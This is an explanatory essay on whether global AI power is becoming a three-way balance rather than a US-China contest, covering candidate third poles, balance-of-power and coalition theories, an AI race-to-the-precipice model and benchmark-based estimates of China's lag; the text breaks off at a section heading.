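# Is AI power moving from a US-China contest to a three-way balance?

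## The three-way claim and the bipolar view it challenges

States now compete for power through artificial intelligence (AI), and most analysts describe this as a contest between the United States and China. Companies in those two countries develop most of the leading AI models, and the two countries hold most of the chips and data centres that such models need. Some writers think that a third force is forming, or could form with enough effort, but they disagree about what it is. Some mean a coalition of mid-sized countries, some mean Europe or India, and a few mean American AI companies acting apart from their government.

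The answer matters most to governments outside the United States and China, which must decide whose AI to use in their schools, hospitals and ministries. With only two centres of AI power, such a government can rely on one of them, or divide its dependence between both and hope that neither objects. A third centre would give it another option, so a threat from Washington or Beijing to cut off access would put less pressure on it.

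In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition of allies that aims to protect the supply of chips, key minerals and the other physical foundations of AI. China followed in July 2026 with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, launched in Shanghai with 29 founding members. Neither is a settled bloc yet, according to Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026), but Washington has reportedly warned the signatories of one of its own AI declarations that they cannot belong to both groupings: "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Experts consulted for AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) think countries may be running out of time to choose freely between the two.

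Some countries benefit from the rivalry for now. Kazakhstan has drawn investment from both sides. In *Everyone is hedging* (Fortune, 2026), the Associated Press describes how competing blocs give power to the "swing countries" between them, but also says Kazakhstan is in a "very precarious spot". The columnist Gideon Rachman is more pessimistic, writing in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

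### What the terms mean

A pole is an actor strong and independent enough that the others must plan around it. A world is unipolar with one pole, bipolar with two, tripolar with three, and multipolar with more than three. Analysts have traditionally counted only countries. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, writes in an essay excerpted by The Living Library that for most of the nearly 400 years since the Peace of Westphalia, the labels depended on how countries divided power among themselves. The definition above uses "actor" because limiting poles to countries would rule out the AI companies without any evidence.

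A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a lab is a company that develops such models. The best-known labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the American side, and DeepSeek and Moonshot on the Chinese side. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Some labs release open-weight models, meaning they publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run a copy without the developer's permission.

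The AI stack is the set of layers AI depends on, from energy and chips to data centres, models and applications. Sovereign AI means a state's effort to control some or all of the stack it relies on.

A middle power is a country or bloc other than the United States and China with enough economic or technical weight to affect how people build or use AI. In August 2025 the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) gave Britain, France and South Korea as examples, describing them as strong in research and deployment but without the full stack for frontier models. It placed "follower states" below them, whose structural constraints keep them from reaching the frontier. Other lists include India, Japan, the Gulf states and the European Union as a whole. The dispute is over whether any of these actors has enough weight to be a pole.

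### The candidates for a third pole

The phrase "third pole" owes some of its recent currency to the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in Delhi in February 2026 as the fourth in a yearly series of international meetings on AI. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes the summit as a turn towards a less Western-centred agenda that championed middle powers and AI sovereignty as a third path of influence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme at the University of Cambridge, went further in a LinkedIn post. He wrote that the most important conversations at the summit were about coordination between middle powers, and that it now seemed "just about possible" that a coalition would assert itself and "might provide an (in my view welcome) third pole in the 'AI race'". Newswav's *Can India become the third pole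 in global AI dominance?* quotes him and gives his explanation for the change of mood, which was that President Trump's threats over Greenland had altered how European and other governments saw the United States.

Ó hÉigeartaigh was guarded about it, citing "many big challenges on that path". One was visible in Delhi, where the governments all spoke of AI sovereignty but meant different things by it, as IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* records. India meant home-grown capability, France meant autonomy from concentrated technological power, and the United States meant that countries should adopt the American stack and run it under local control. A coalition with such different aims can still bargain together, but it would struggle to agree on what to build. Access to semiconductors is another obstacle. Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty*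 (2026) defines middle powers as states that want more autonomy in AI but do not control semiconductor supply chains.

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, makes a more modest version of the coalition claim. Its *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concedes that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but argues that together they can preserve "meaningful technological agency", which here means keeping a real choice between suppliers. That choice is worth having, but it is much less than being a pole, since a group of well-organised customers can have it.

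India sometimes appears as a third pole in its own right. Singh, in *China Leads, the U.S. Innovates*, calls the AI race of 2026 a triangle in which the United States dominates invention, China leads in deployment and India defines "interoperability and access". His evidence includes an American plan to invite India into Pax Silica, which is odd support for a third pole. The invitation shows that the United States values India, but accepting it would move India closer to an existing pole. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* points to the same difficulty, noting that India presents itself as the leader of a new technological non-alignment while it depends on large technology companies for critical infrastructure.

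More has been written about the European version. Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) proposes that Europe lead a stack separate from the American and Chinese ones, with partners such as Brazil, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Its supporters expect more competition and an alternative in keeping with democratic norms. But the proposal rejects full sovereignty as unrealistic for any country, and aims instead for enough control of the layers where Europe has an advantage to secure "a seat at the table". Ideally, the stack would also include the United States. That might be excellent policy, but it would not create a third pole, because the United States and China would have no separate actor to plan around.

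Later events have made the European case even less clear. Elena Yurieva, in *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, calls the EU the "third player on the board" but concedes that the order looks bipolar at first glance. The EU declined to sign Pax Silica at its launch, then joined in June 2026, weeks after adopting a package of measures for its own technological sovereignty. Yurieva describes this as taking part in one coalition while trying to keep enough autonomy to build another centre of influence. She thinks three outcomes are possible, none of them a settled balance of three poles: Europe manages this double position, the world settles into two camps, or the world fragments as countries build regional alternatives.

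The last candidate is the labs. In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (2021), written before the current generation of AI, Bremmer described the world as "not unipolar, not bipolar, not multipolar" but "technopolar", meaning that big technology companies had become geopolitical actors themselves. His best-known example is Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which supplied the Starlink satellite terminals that kept Ukraine online after Russia invaded in 2022. Musk later refused to extend the coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian navy, and, according to Bremmer, even the Pentagon could not change his mind.

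Adam Segal, who directs the digital policy programme at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy institute, applies similar reasoning to AI in *The AI Balance of Power*. He observes that the frontier labs hold most of the ability to develop new models and most of the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses, which makes the labs "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right". They could set technical standards that pre-empt regulators, or cut weaker states off from models and compute in a dispute over taxes. They also far outspend the American government. Private AI investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal funding for nondefence AI research was roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year.

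Yet Segal calls the present world bipolar, and Bremmer, in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (May 2025), finds "two poles of concentrated power": a United States where a handful of technology firms and their leaders have extraordinary influence over public policy, and a China where the firms serve the Communist Party. On this account, the companies have changed the American pole from within rather than become a third. World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World* disputed Bremmer's earlier, bolder thesis. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* comes closest to treating the companies as a separate contender, but it describes a four-way struggle between the United States, China, middle powers and Big Tech.

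The claim about labs also applies mainly to the United States. Segal has little doubt that the Chinese Communist Party commands the country's technology sector, even where the interests of firms and the state diverge. So if companies do become a pole, they'll be American, and the question is how far they can act against Washington's wishes.

### The case for two

Segal argues for bipolarity in both the present and the future. His argument about the present is that AI capacity is concentrated in the United States and China. The two countries produce most of the notable models and together had about 90 percent of the world's AI chip cluster performance in May 2025. The United States also attracts the best researchers, while China trains close to half of those in the top tier.

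The argument about the future is conditional, and it is the more serious one for anyone hoping for a third pole. Many lab leaders believe in scaling laws, which hold that a model's performance improves at predictable rates as its size, training data and compute grow. If that continues, whoever has the most compute will tend to have the best models, and the cost of entry will keep rising. Segal adds that if advanced models can help develop their successors, those already ahead will improve faster. If both conditions hold, the gap will widen and the middle powers "will never be able to catch up". Late entrants in other industries can often catch up slowly by buying last year's technology, but in Segal's scenario they would fall further behind while doing so.

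He does not assert that this will happen. He says that more sceptical researchers doubt that superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every field, is coming at all. He also gives the middle powers' reply, which is that they hope spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it. If they are right, a country could gain most of the benefit of AI without training a frontier model. That would make it richer and better placed to bargain, but it would still be buying or borrowing the models.

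Aditya Vashistha, who leads the Global AI Initiative at Cornell University, takes the dominance of the United States and China as given in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) and criticizes its effects on everyone else. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), people all over the world now depend on AI, while a few actors elsewhere decide on the safety standards, the languages a model supports and whose values it reflects. Vashistha supports this with an estimate that the United States received about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026 and China 10 percent, which left 18 percent for all other countries together. Vashistha concludes that the billions of people outside the two countries deserve a say in what AI is for and how it is governed. One can accept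 this moral argument and still think a third pole unlikely, and the argument only has force if no third pole exists yet.

Other writers explain how the dependence arises. Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that the two countries are building "AI empires". According to a summary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), neither country has to recruit allies or coerce anyone, because every state that wants advanced AI must come to one of them for models, cloud services or hardware. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) states without qualification that the United States and China will control the future of AI. By October, Sam Winter-Levy was treating the outcome as more open. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), written with Alasdair Phillips-Robins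 and Teddy Tawil, sets out four scenarios "for an uncertain future".

The bipolar view has one weakness, which is its assumption that concentrated AI power forces other countries to take sides. Two countries can hold nearly all the compute and still be unable to make the others choose between them. Commentators at UTS (2025) wrote in May of that year that non-alignment was "becoming untenable" and that a cooperative, multipolar order was giving way to "a hardened bipolar contest". More than a year later, Kazakhstan was still taking money from both the US and China.

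### One pole, or many

The figures that support the bipolar view could also support calling AI nearly unipolar, with China as the largest of the other powers. The American share of new computing capacity is seven times China's. ICTworks, a blog on technology and development, reports that the United States exceeds China, the EU and the rest of the world combined in both the patents and the market value of its firms, and that the EU is level with China on patents.

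But poles need not be equal. China counts as one if it can build frontier models without American permission and if Washington has to plan around it. Much of American policy, including the export controls that limit sales of advanced chips abroad, makes sense only on that assumption. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in the technology, despite the Trump administration's plan for "winning" the race, which gives reason to doubt that one winner will emerge later.

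The opposite objection is that capability is spreading to many actors, so a count of two or three will soon be too low. The usual example is DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose model caused a stir in early 2025 because its developers had worked under American trade restrictions. *The AI Race* (2025), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, concludes that the barriers to entry have fallen and that other nations may soon build their own AI ecosystems. But DeepSeek came out of one of the two countries that already had the talent, the capital and a large stock of chips. Its success shows that China is closing on the United States, but it is little evidence that countries without those resources, such as Brazil, could do the same.

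Open-weight models spread the ability to use a strong model, but the ability to make the next one spreads much more slowly. Still, the question is open enough that the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* asked foreign policy specialists in 2026 to predict how frontier capabilities and the institutions around them would affect the global order by 2035.

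### How to recognise a pole

Because there are so many candidates, it helps to set the criteria before assessing them. The definition requires both strength and independence, and four tests follow from it.

1. The actor builds frontier models itself.
2. It secures its own inputs: chips, energy, data centres, capital and skilled people.
3. It can withstand pressure from the other poles.
4. Others adjust their plans to it.

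The first test rules out a country that runs somebody else's open-weight model. Such a country is safer than one that rents access, because no foreign company can switch off the copy it holds. But it has no right to the next version, and if the developer stops publishing, its models will become outdated. A coalition passes the test if any member, or a joint project of several members, can build frontier models.

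Nobody passes the second test if it means self-sufficiency. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces nearly all of the chips that the American firm Nvidia designs, and TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, using German optics. Brookings cites this chain as evidence that even the United States lacks full control of its stack. The test is more sensibly read as whether an outsider could stop the supply for long without suffering comparable harm. The United States passes that version because it can retaliate against almost anyone. Europe does better than its record in models would suggest because of ASML, though being able to block others doesn't mean it can build a stack of its own.

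The third test is pressure, which can come from an actor's own government as well as from a rival, and this is where the labs look most exposed. Segal recounts how the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the American military was using the company's model Claude in operations in Iran. One may read the episode as proof that the state can punish a lab or that it needs one. Segal concludes that nobody has yet settled whether the firms or the state should govern AI.

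The fourth test is whether others adjust their behavior to an actor, and an actor can pass it without passing the other three. American technology companies have adjusted to Europe by signing the EU's code of practice for AI, even though Europe builds few frontier models. An actor that passes only this test has influence, but to be a pole it would have to pass all four, at least roughly. People who exaggerate the case for a third pole usually treat strength on one test as strength on the others.

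### Why a third pole might not bring a stable balance

The phrase "three-way balance" implies both that there are three poles and that the arrangement lasts. "Tripartite equilibrium" is a convenient name for the combination, but no established school of thought backs it, and the writers above argue mainly about whether there are three poles. Whether the arrangement lasts needs a separate test. A balance is stable if no actor can gain by overturning it and if it survives shocks, such as a sudden jump in one lab's capability, a halt in chip supplies or a change of government in a major capital.

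A third pole could pass all four tests one year and fail this one the next. Suppose a dozen middle powers pooled their money and chips and trained a frontier model together. The other two poles would have to plan around them, and the obvious move would be to offer one or two key members better terms for leaving. The pole would be real for as long as its members stayed. It could also fall behind with every member still in it if Segal's second condition holds and the leaders' models speed up work on their successors. Or the two larger poles might dislike the newcomer more than they dislike each other and jointly restrict its supplies.

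A balance could also be stable with only two poles. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) reports that some who compare the present rivalry to the Cold War have a two-sided contest in mind. So evidence for or against an emerging third pole would not by itself be good or bad news for anyone who wants stability. Europe's present position shows how much can depend on what others will tolerate. The EU belongs to Pax Silica while investing in its own technological base, and Yurieva says it is unknown how the coalition's other members will come to view this.

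## What theory says about the stability of two-way and three-way balances

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how many great powers make for a stable world. They have mostly compared two powers with many, because there is no agreed modern example of exactly three. The theory of three-way balances is a smaller field that draws partly on sociology and game theory, and its main conclusions contradict one another.

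Motin (2024) points out in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* that theorists distinguish peace, the absence of war, from stability, the continued existence of the same structure. If three powers fight constantly but none of them falls, the structure is stable but not peaceful.

### Waltz's case for two

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued from 1964 onwards that the international system is most stable with two great powers. Each knows its main rival and watches it closely. Neither needs allies much, because no other state is strong enough to tip the balance, so each responds to the other's gains through its own efforts at home. When there are several great powers, they also depend on alliances, so a state may follow a reckless ally into war or hold back in the hope that another will stop an aggressor. Waltz (2000) also held that competition among several powers is more complicated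 because they are less certain of each other's strength.

Earlier in 1964, Karl Deutsch and David Singer had argued the opposite, on the grounds that a state facing several powers can give less attention to each, which makes a quarrel less likely to escalate. The evidence for Waltz's view also came largely from the Cold War, when both sides had nuclear weapons, which might have kept the peace whatever the number of powers.

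The game theorists Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose raised a different objection. In Motin's summary, they argued that a two-power system can't correct for decline, because if one side weakens, no other country is large enough to join it and restore the balance. Waltz's answer is that the weaker side can build up its own strength. In AI, this works if a country that has fallen behind can catch up by spending more. It would work much less well in the scenario Segal describes, where the leaders' models speed up the development of their successors, because the leader would then gain more from each year's effort than the country behind it.

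### Schweller and the triangle of the 1930s

Two powers have one relationship to manage, while three have three. Any two of the three can combine, which leaves the third with no other power to ask for help. Motin concludes that tripolarity has the tension of a two-power system without the flexibility of a system with many powers.

Randall Schweller's *Deadly Imbalances* (1998), on the origins of the Second World War, is the fullest study of three-way balances. Rose, in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, reviewed it among works that look inside states as well as at the balance between them. Schweller treats Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States as the three poles after 1936. He distinguishes four distributions of strength, and also considers whether each power is content with the existing order or wants to overturn it, because this affects how it behaves.

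Motin reads this work as showing that competition among three powers never settles into a stable balance. Even if all three are equal, an agreement between two leaves the third facing twice its own strength. Even limited cooperation between two therefore threatens the third's survival.

Unequal powers have a different problem, which Motin illustrates with an example from Schweller. Suppose A has nine points of strength, B six and C three. If A and B defeat C and divide its points, A ends with eleven and B with seven. If A and C defeat B, A ends with thirteen and C with five. In both cases the junior partner has helped create a rival it cannot match. If B and C defeat A, B ends with twelve and C with six. C is still weaker than B, but stronger than if it had won alongside A. So the two weaker powers should ally against the strongest.

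R. Harrison Wagner had used a similar triangle in 1986 to argue that three-power systems are peaceful. If A attacks B and absorbs its resources, C can never make up the difference, so C has to help B. A can foresee this, so it doesn't attack. Wagner and Schweller disagree about whether the third power will act in time. Wagner's argument depends on C seeing the danger at once and helping B. In August 1939 the Soviet Union instead signed a pact with Germany, and it then seized part of Poland. The pact lasted less than two years, which supports Wagner's view of where the Soviet interest lay but not his assumption that states act on such an interest quickly.

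Motin examines three historical cases: the successors of Alexander the Great in the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and the Chinese dynasties of the late sixth century. He concludes that tripolar systems are more warlike than others, that the two weaker powers usually join forces, and that when one power collapses the other two race to seize what it had. Three cases are thin evidence for a general law, and all of them are ancient and have a first, second and third power of clearly different strength. Motin also counts only wars that involved most of the great powers, because records of smaller wars are poor, and he tests only for peace, not stability.

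The twentieth century doesn't provide a clear example of a three-way balance either. Motin disputes Schweller's description of the system as having three leading powers, because Schweller's own figures for military power in 1940 also put France among them.

### Caplow's theory of coalitions

Theodore Caplow, an American sociologist, approached the problem from the study of small groups. His 1956 theory rests on four assumptions, which Shenoy (1978) quotes in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* before restating the theory mathematically. First, members of a three-member group may differ in strength, and a stronger member can control a weaker one and will try to. Second, each member prefers controlling two others to controlling one, and controlling one to controlling none. Third, members' strengths add up when they combine. Fourth, if a strong member tries to force a weaker one into a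 bad alliance, the attempt provokes an opposing alliance.

From these assumptions Caplow worked out which pairs would form. He listed six patterns in 1956 and added the last two in 1959.

| Relative strength of A, B and C | Coalitions Caplow expects |
|---|---|
| A = B = C | Any pair |
| A > B, B = C, A < B + C | B and C |
| A < B, B = C | A and B, or A and C |
| A > B + C, B = C | None |
| A > B > C, A < B + C | A and C, or B and C |
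| A > B > C, A > B + C | None |
| A > B > C, A = B + C | A and B, or A and C |
| A = B + C, B = C | A and B, or A and C |

In the fifth row, where all three differ in strength and none outweighs the other two combined, every coalition Caplow expects includes the weakest member, C. B prefers to ally with C because B would dominate C but be subordinate to A, and either alliance would control the member left out. A would take either partner, and Caplow's assumptions give C no reason to prefer either A or B. Shenoy finds that if the three start out separate and every possible move is equally likely, B and C end up together two times in three.

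William Gamson's 1961 theory gives a firmer answer by assuming that allies split the winnings in proportion to the strength each brings. Each player therefore wants to join the weakest coalition that can still win. If A, B and C have strengths of 45, 35 and 20, the theory predicts an alliance of B and C, with a combined strength of 55. C would get 36 percent of the winnings with B but only 31 percent with A.

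Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested Caplow's predictions in 1957 with a board game, which Shenoy describes. Three players raced to a finishing square, and each moved by the roll of a die multiplied by a fixed weight. Any two could permanently combine their positions and weights and share a prize of 100 points. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, which are close to 45, 35 and 20 percent of the total, the two weaker players combined in 59 of 90 games and the strongest and weakest in 20. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the strongest player was bound to win even if the other two combined. No coalition formed in 60 of those 90 games, but two players still formed one in the other 30.

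The theory predicts behavior fairly well in a parlour game. Unlike the players, states can leave an alliance, and they compete for a prize whose size isn't fixed.

### Conditions for a balance among three

Niou and Ordeshook asked what would let every state survive when no authority stands above them. In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986), they assume that leaders want more resources but limit that desire out of concern for their own country's survival. In later work, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose define two kinds of stability. A system is stable when no state risks losing its sovereignty. Resources are stable when shares of wealth and power can change only because some economies grow faster than others. The first kind allows a state to lose resources as long as it survives.

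Let each state have a share of total resources, with the shares adding up to 1, and let a coalition win if it holds more than half. The condition for survival is that every state must be able to turn some losing coalition into a winning one. In symbols, for each state i there must be a group S without it such that

r(S) ≤ 1/2 < r(S) + r(i),

where r means the share held. A state that cannot do this is of no use to anyone as an ally, and nobody has a reason to save it.

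For two states the condition holds only if their shares are exactly equal. For three states, with A the strongest, it reduces to

A ≤ B + C.

The objection to Waltz has a mathematical version. Two powers can both survive only if their resources are equal, whereas three can all survive under a wide range of distributions. This assumes that the side with more resources always wins. If defence is easier than attack, two unequal powers can coexist indefinitely.

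If three states hold 45, 35 and 20 percent of total power, any two outweigh the third, since even the two weakest together have 55 percent. Each state can therefore help to balance any other. If the shares are 75, 15 and 10 percent, the two weaker states together have only a third of the strongest state's power and cannot balance it, so they survive only because it lets them. The division of new computing capacity that Vashistha cites is close to this second case, with the United States as the dominant power.

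Shares can shift considerably even in the balanced case. Suppose the states with 45 and 35 threaten the one with 20. The weakest can offer five points to the strongest, which accepts because it gains without a fight. The shares are now 50, 35 and 15. The two smaller states can no longer defeat the largest, because their combined share only equals its own. Neither will help the largest against the other, because any further gain would make it dominant. All three survive, but the weakest has a smaller share than before.

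The theories also conflict. In Schweller's example of nine, six and three, the strongest power has exactly half of the total. Motin argues that this gives the two weaker powers a reason to attack the strongest together. Caplow expects the strongest to take one of the others as a partner, because the two weaker powers together can block it but cannot control it. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, no power can gain by making a move, so the distribution stays the same. The three theories disagree because they assume different aims: a better position after a war for Motin, control over others now for Caplow, and survival first and gain second for Niou and Ordeshook.

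Whether a fourth state matters depends on the shares of the other three. If four states held 30, 30, 30 and 10 percent of the world's resources, the smallest would have no bargaining power, because any two of the larger states would have a majority without it and no larger state could get one by adding it. With shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10, the smallest would have some, because the states with 30 and 20 would have exactly half between them and need one more partner to win.

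### What the arithmetic leaves out

Of all the factors missing from their models, the theorists tried hardest to add geography. Niou and Ordeshook (1987), in *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems*, show that in stable systems only particular countries can act as the balancer that joins whichever side is weaker. Britain could do so in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but Germany, in the middle of the continent, faced different imperatives between 1871 and 1945. For AI, the equivalent of geography is a country's position in the supply chain. A country that makes an irreplaceable machine may matter more than its share of chips suggests, and a country with many chips may depend on a rival for replacements.

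The sums are also valid only if countries can combine their strengths. Soldiers from two countries can attack the same enemy, but before chips in two countries can train one model, their owners have to agree on who pays, where the data goes and who controls the result. Training also works best when the chips are close together. A coalition with 35 percent of the world's compute spread over a dozen members is therefore weaker than a single country with 35 percent. Motin makes a related argument that the European Union is not a great power because it lacks unity of command.

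In the models, a winning coalition can take everything the loser has. Nobody can conquer an AI industry this way, though a stronger power might cut off its supplies or hire away its engineers. Outright elimination is therefore less likely and slow decline more likely, but none of the inequalities above describes slow decline.

### More racers, more risk

The theories so far assume that strength is dangerous only when an enemy has it. A new technology can also harm everyone, including its maker, if competitors rush to build it. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this risk in a race to build the first transformative AI. It assumes that the first such AI will be so powerful that finishing second is worth little, and that a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the model fits any technology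 with these two features.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins, and the chance of disaster is then 1 − s, where s is the winner's precaution. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

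Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by 0.2. If the leader's precaution level exceeds 0.2 divided by e, the level of enmity between the teams, the other team does better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. The risk of disaster therefore rises as the lead narrows or enmity grows. With complete enmity (e = 1), the leader can take precautions only up to 0.2 without giving the other team this incentive, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With enmity at one half, the limit rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent.

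*Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, finds that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill, and that danger rises as teams learn more about each other. Both effects appear in a simple case with complete enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The figures are average chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Three teams |
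|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 75% |

A third team makes it more likely that somebody is close behind the leader. Information increases the danger because the teams then know exactly how much caution they must give up to win. If skill varies twice as much, two uninformed teams take full precautions and face no risk, while three still face a risk of 33 percent.

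The percentages illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of how likely a real disaster is. The assumption that the winner takes everything is also doubtful while rival labs keep overtaking each other, though it would become more plausible if one lab's AI could improve itself faster than others could follow. Still, the model gives a reason besides the risk of war to be wary of a third pole. A middle-power coalition might make the distribution of power fairer and the race more hurried, depending on whether it tried to reach the frontier first or only to stay near it.

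### The nuclear precedent

The closest military comparison is the nuclear relationship between the United States, Russia and China. In *Tripolar Instability*, Litwak argues that China's rise as a nuclear peer is replacing a two-sided order with a three-sided one, and that the "balance of terror" is becoming less stable in the process. He connects this to the dismantling of arms control agreements, destabilizing new technologies, Russian threats over Ukraine and Chinese exercises around Taiwan. Because these are all happening at once, it is hard to tell how much of the danger comes from having three rivals instead of two.

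Three-way balances may be less stable than two-way ones partly for an arithmetical reason. Two states that each insist on an arsenal as large as the other's can both be satisfied with equal numbers. Suppose instead that three states, with arsenals of size A, B and C, each insist on matching the other two combined, in case those two act together. Then A ≥ B + C, B ≥ A + C and C ≥ A + B. Adding these gives A + B + C ≥ 2(A + B + C), which is impossible for any total above zero. So however much the three build, at least one of them will think it has too little.

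However, deterrence doesn't require parity. A state that can absorb a first strike and still destroy its attacker's cities is safe even if it has far fewer warheads. Motin counts a state as a great power in the nuclear age only if it has this ability, and so excludes Cold War China. If all three states have it, the inequalities about shares matter much less, because the weakest can protect itself without an ally. The nuclear triangle is then unstable only if its members pursue parity or fear losing their ability to retaliate.

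AI offers no such protection. A country can still destroy a city with an old missile, but it cannot use an old model to stop a rival that has a better one. AI rankings also change within months, whereas a large arsenal takes years to build. A coalition formed to balance the current leader might therefore face a different one before its data centres were running.

The other difference is that the strength of an AI model is much harder to judge from outside than the size of a missile force, whose silos satellites and inspectors can count. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that this is a lasting feature of the technology, because even developers can only partly understand large models, and governments and companies have reasons to keep secret what they do know. The great powers therefore cannot credibly verify one another's capabilities or promises.

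Opening AI labs to inspection, as in arms control, could reduce the risk of war but increase the risk of accidents. Waltz worried that states uncertain of each other's capabilities may misjudge them and blunder into a fight. In the race model, however, teams that know exactly how close they are skimp more on safety. If states could design an inspection regime that confirmed safety measures without revealing who was ahead, they would avoid much of this trade-off.

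### Influence without being a pole

Tran sees an opening for smaller countries in the difficulty of verification. If outsiders cannot see inside a model, they have to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules, and the institutions that run these gain authority. The great powers distrust each other's institutions, so a technically able country with ties to both could act as a go-between. Tran calls such countries "technological swing states", meaning that they have real technical capacity but cannot impose rules on the whole system.

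Tran describes three ways of using this position and illustrates each with a country. South Korea delays and hedges. It is the second-largest producer of semiconductors and depends on the United States for its security, but more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. When Washington restricted sales of chipmaking equipment, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese plants. This gave the companies more time before they had to make expensive and irreversible choices.

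Singapore cooperates with different partners on different tasks. Its strengths are in data centres, undersea cables and rules for using AI, where it can work with several partners more easily than it could on a chip factory. Its 2019 Model AI Governance Framework draws on international practice, and Tran reports that industry groups have adopted it as a template. India works to shape the debate over AI. As host of the 2023 G20 summit, it moved the discussion from security and precaution towards development and inclusion, and Tran says this language entered later negotiations.

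A broker has to meet only the last of the four tests for a pole, which is that others adjust to it. But it could help steady a two-way balance by giving the two sides a channel that both accept.

The evidence is weaker for certification than for hedging. None of Tran's three cases shows a go-between certifying American AI to China's satisfaction, or Chinese AI to America's. Tran presents the cases as a first exploration, not a full causal theory, and acknowledges that the study gives little attention to companies and the EU. The Korean case also shows how quickly a broker's position can weaken. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke the waivers, which had always been at the American executive's discretion.

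## Tests of how capable the models are

Each power's strength in AI has to be measured before theories about coalitions can be applied, because those theories take strength as known. The most direct public evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to many models and mark in the same way. Benchmarks are mainly relevant to the first of the four tests for a pole, whether an actor builds frontier models itself. The United States clearly passes. China is close enough that analysts debate how many months behind it is, and every other country with a score is much further back.

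### From test scores to months

A single benchmark soon stops being useful, because the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from exam marking, where statisticians estimate pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty at the same time.

The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how this works for AI. Each model gets one number, its capability C, and each benchmark gets two. One is its difficulty D, the capability a model needs to score 50 percent. The other is its slope a, which measures how steeply scores rise with capability. The expected score is then

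score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50 percent, and one with a capability of 160 should score 73 percent. Epoch finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores it has, so it can rate a model that has been tested on only some of the benchmarks. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each model's rating is a single number, so it can't show that a model is good at mathematics and poor at hacking.

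Epoch converts the gap in points into a lag in months. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time since that date. From 2023 to the end of 2025, it averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4, by then 14 months old. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

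Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, has 157.3 points in the scores that Epoch AI collected on 1 September. OpenAI had passed that level on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6, so Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind at release. No Chinese lab had released a better model by 1 September, so the lag had grown to six months. The best American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was 5.2 points ahead of it.

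### Why eight points became four months

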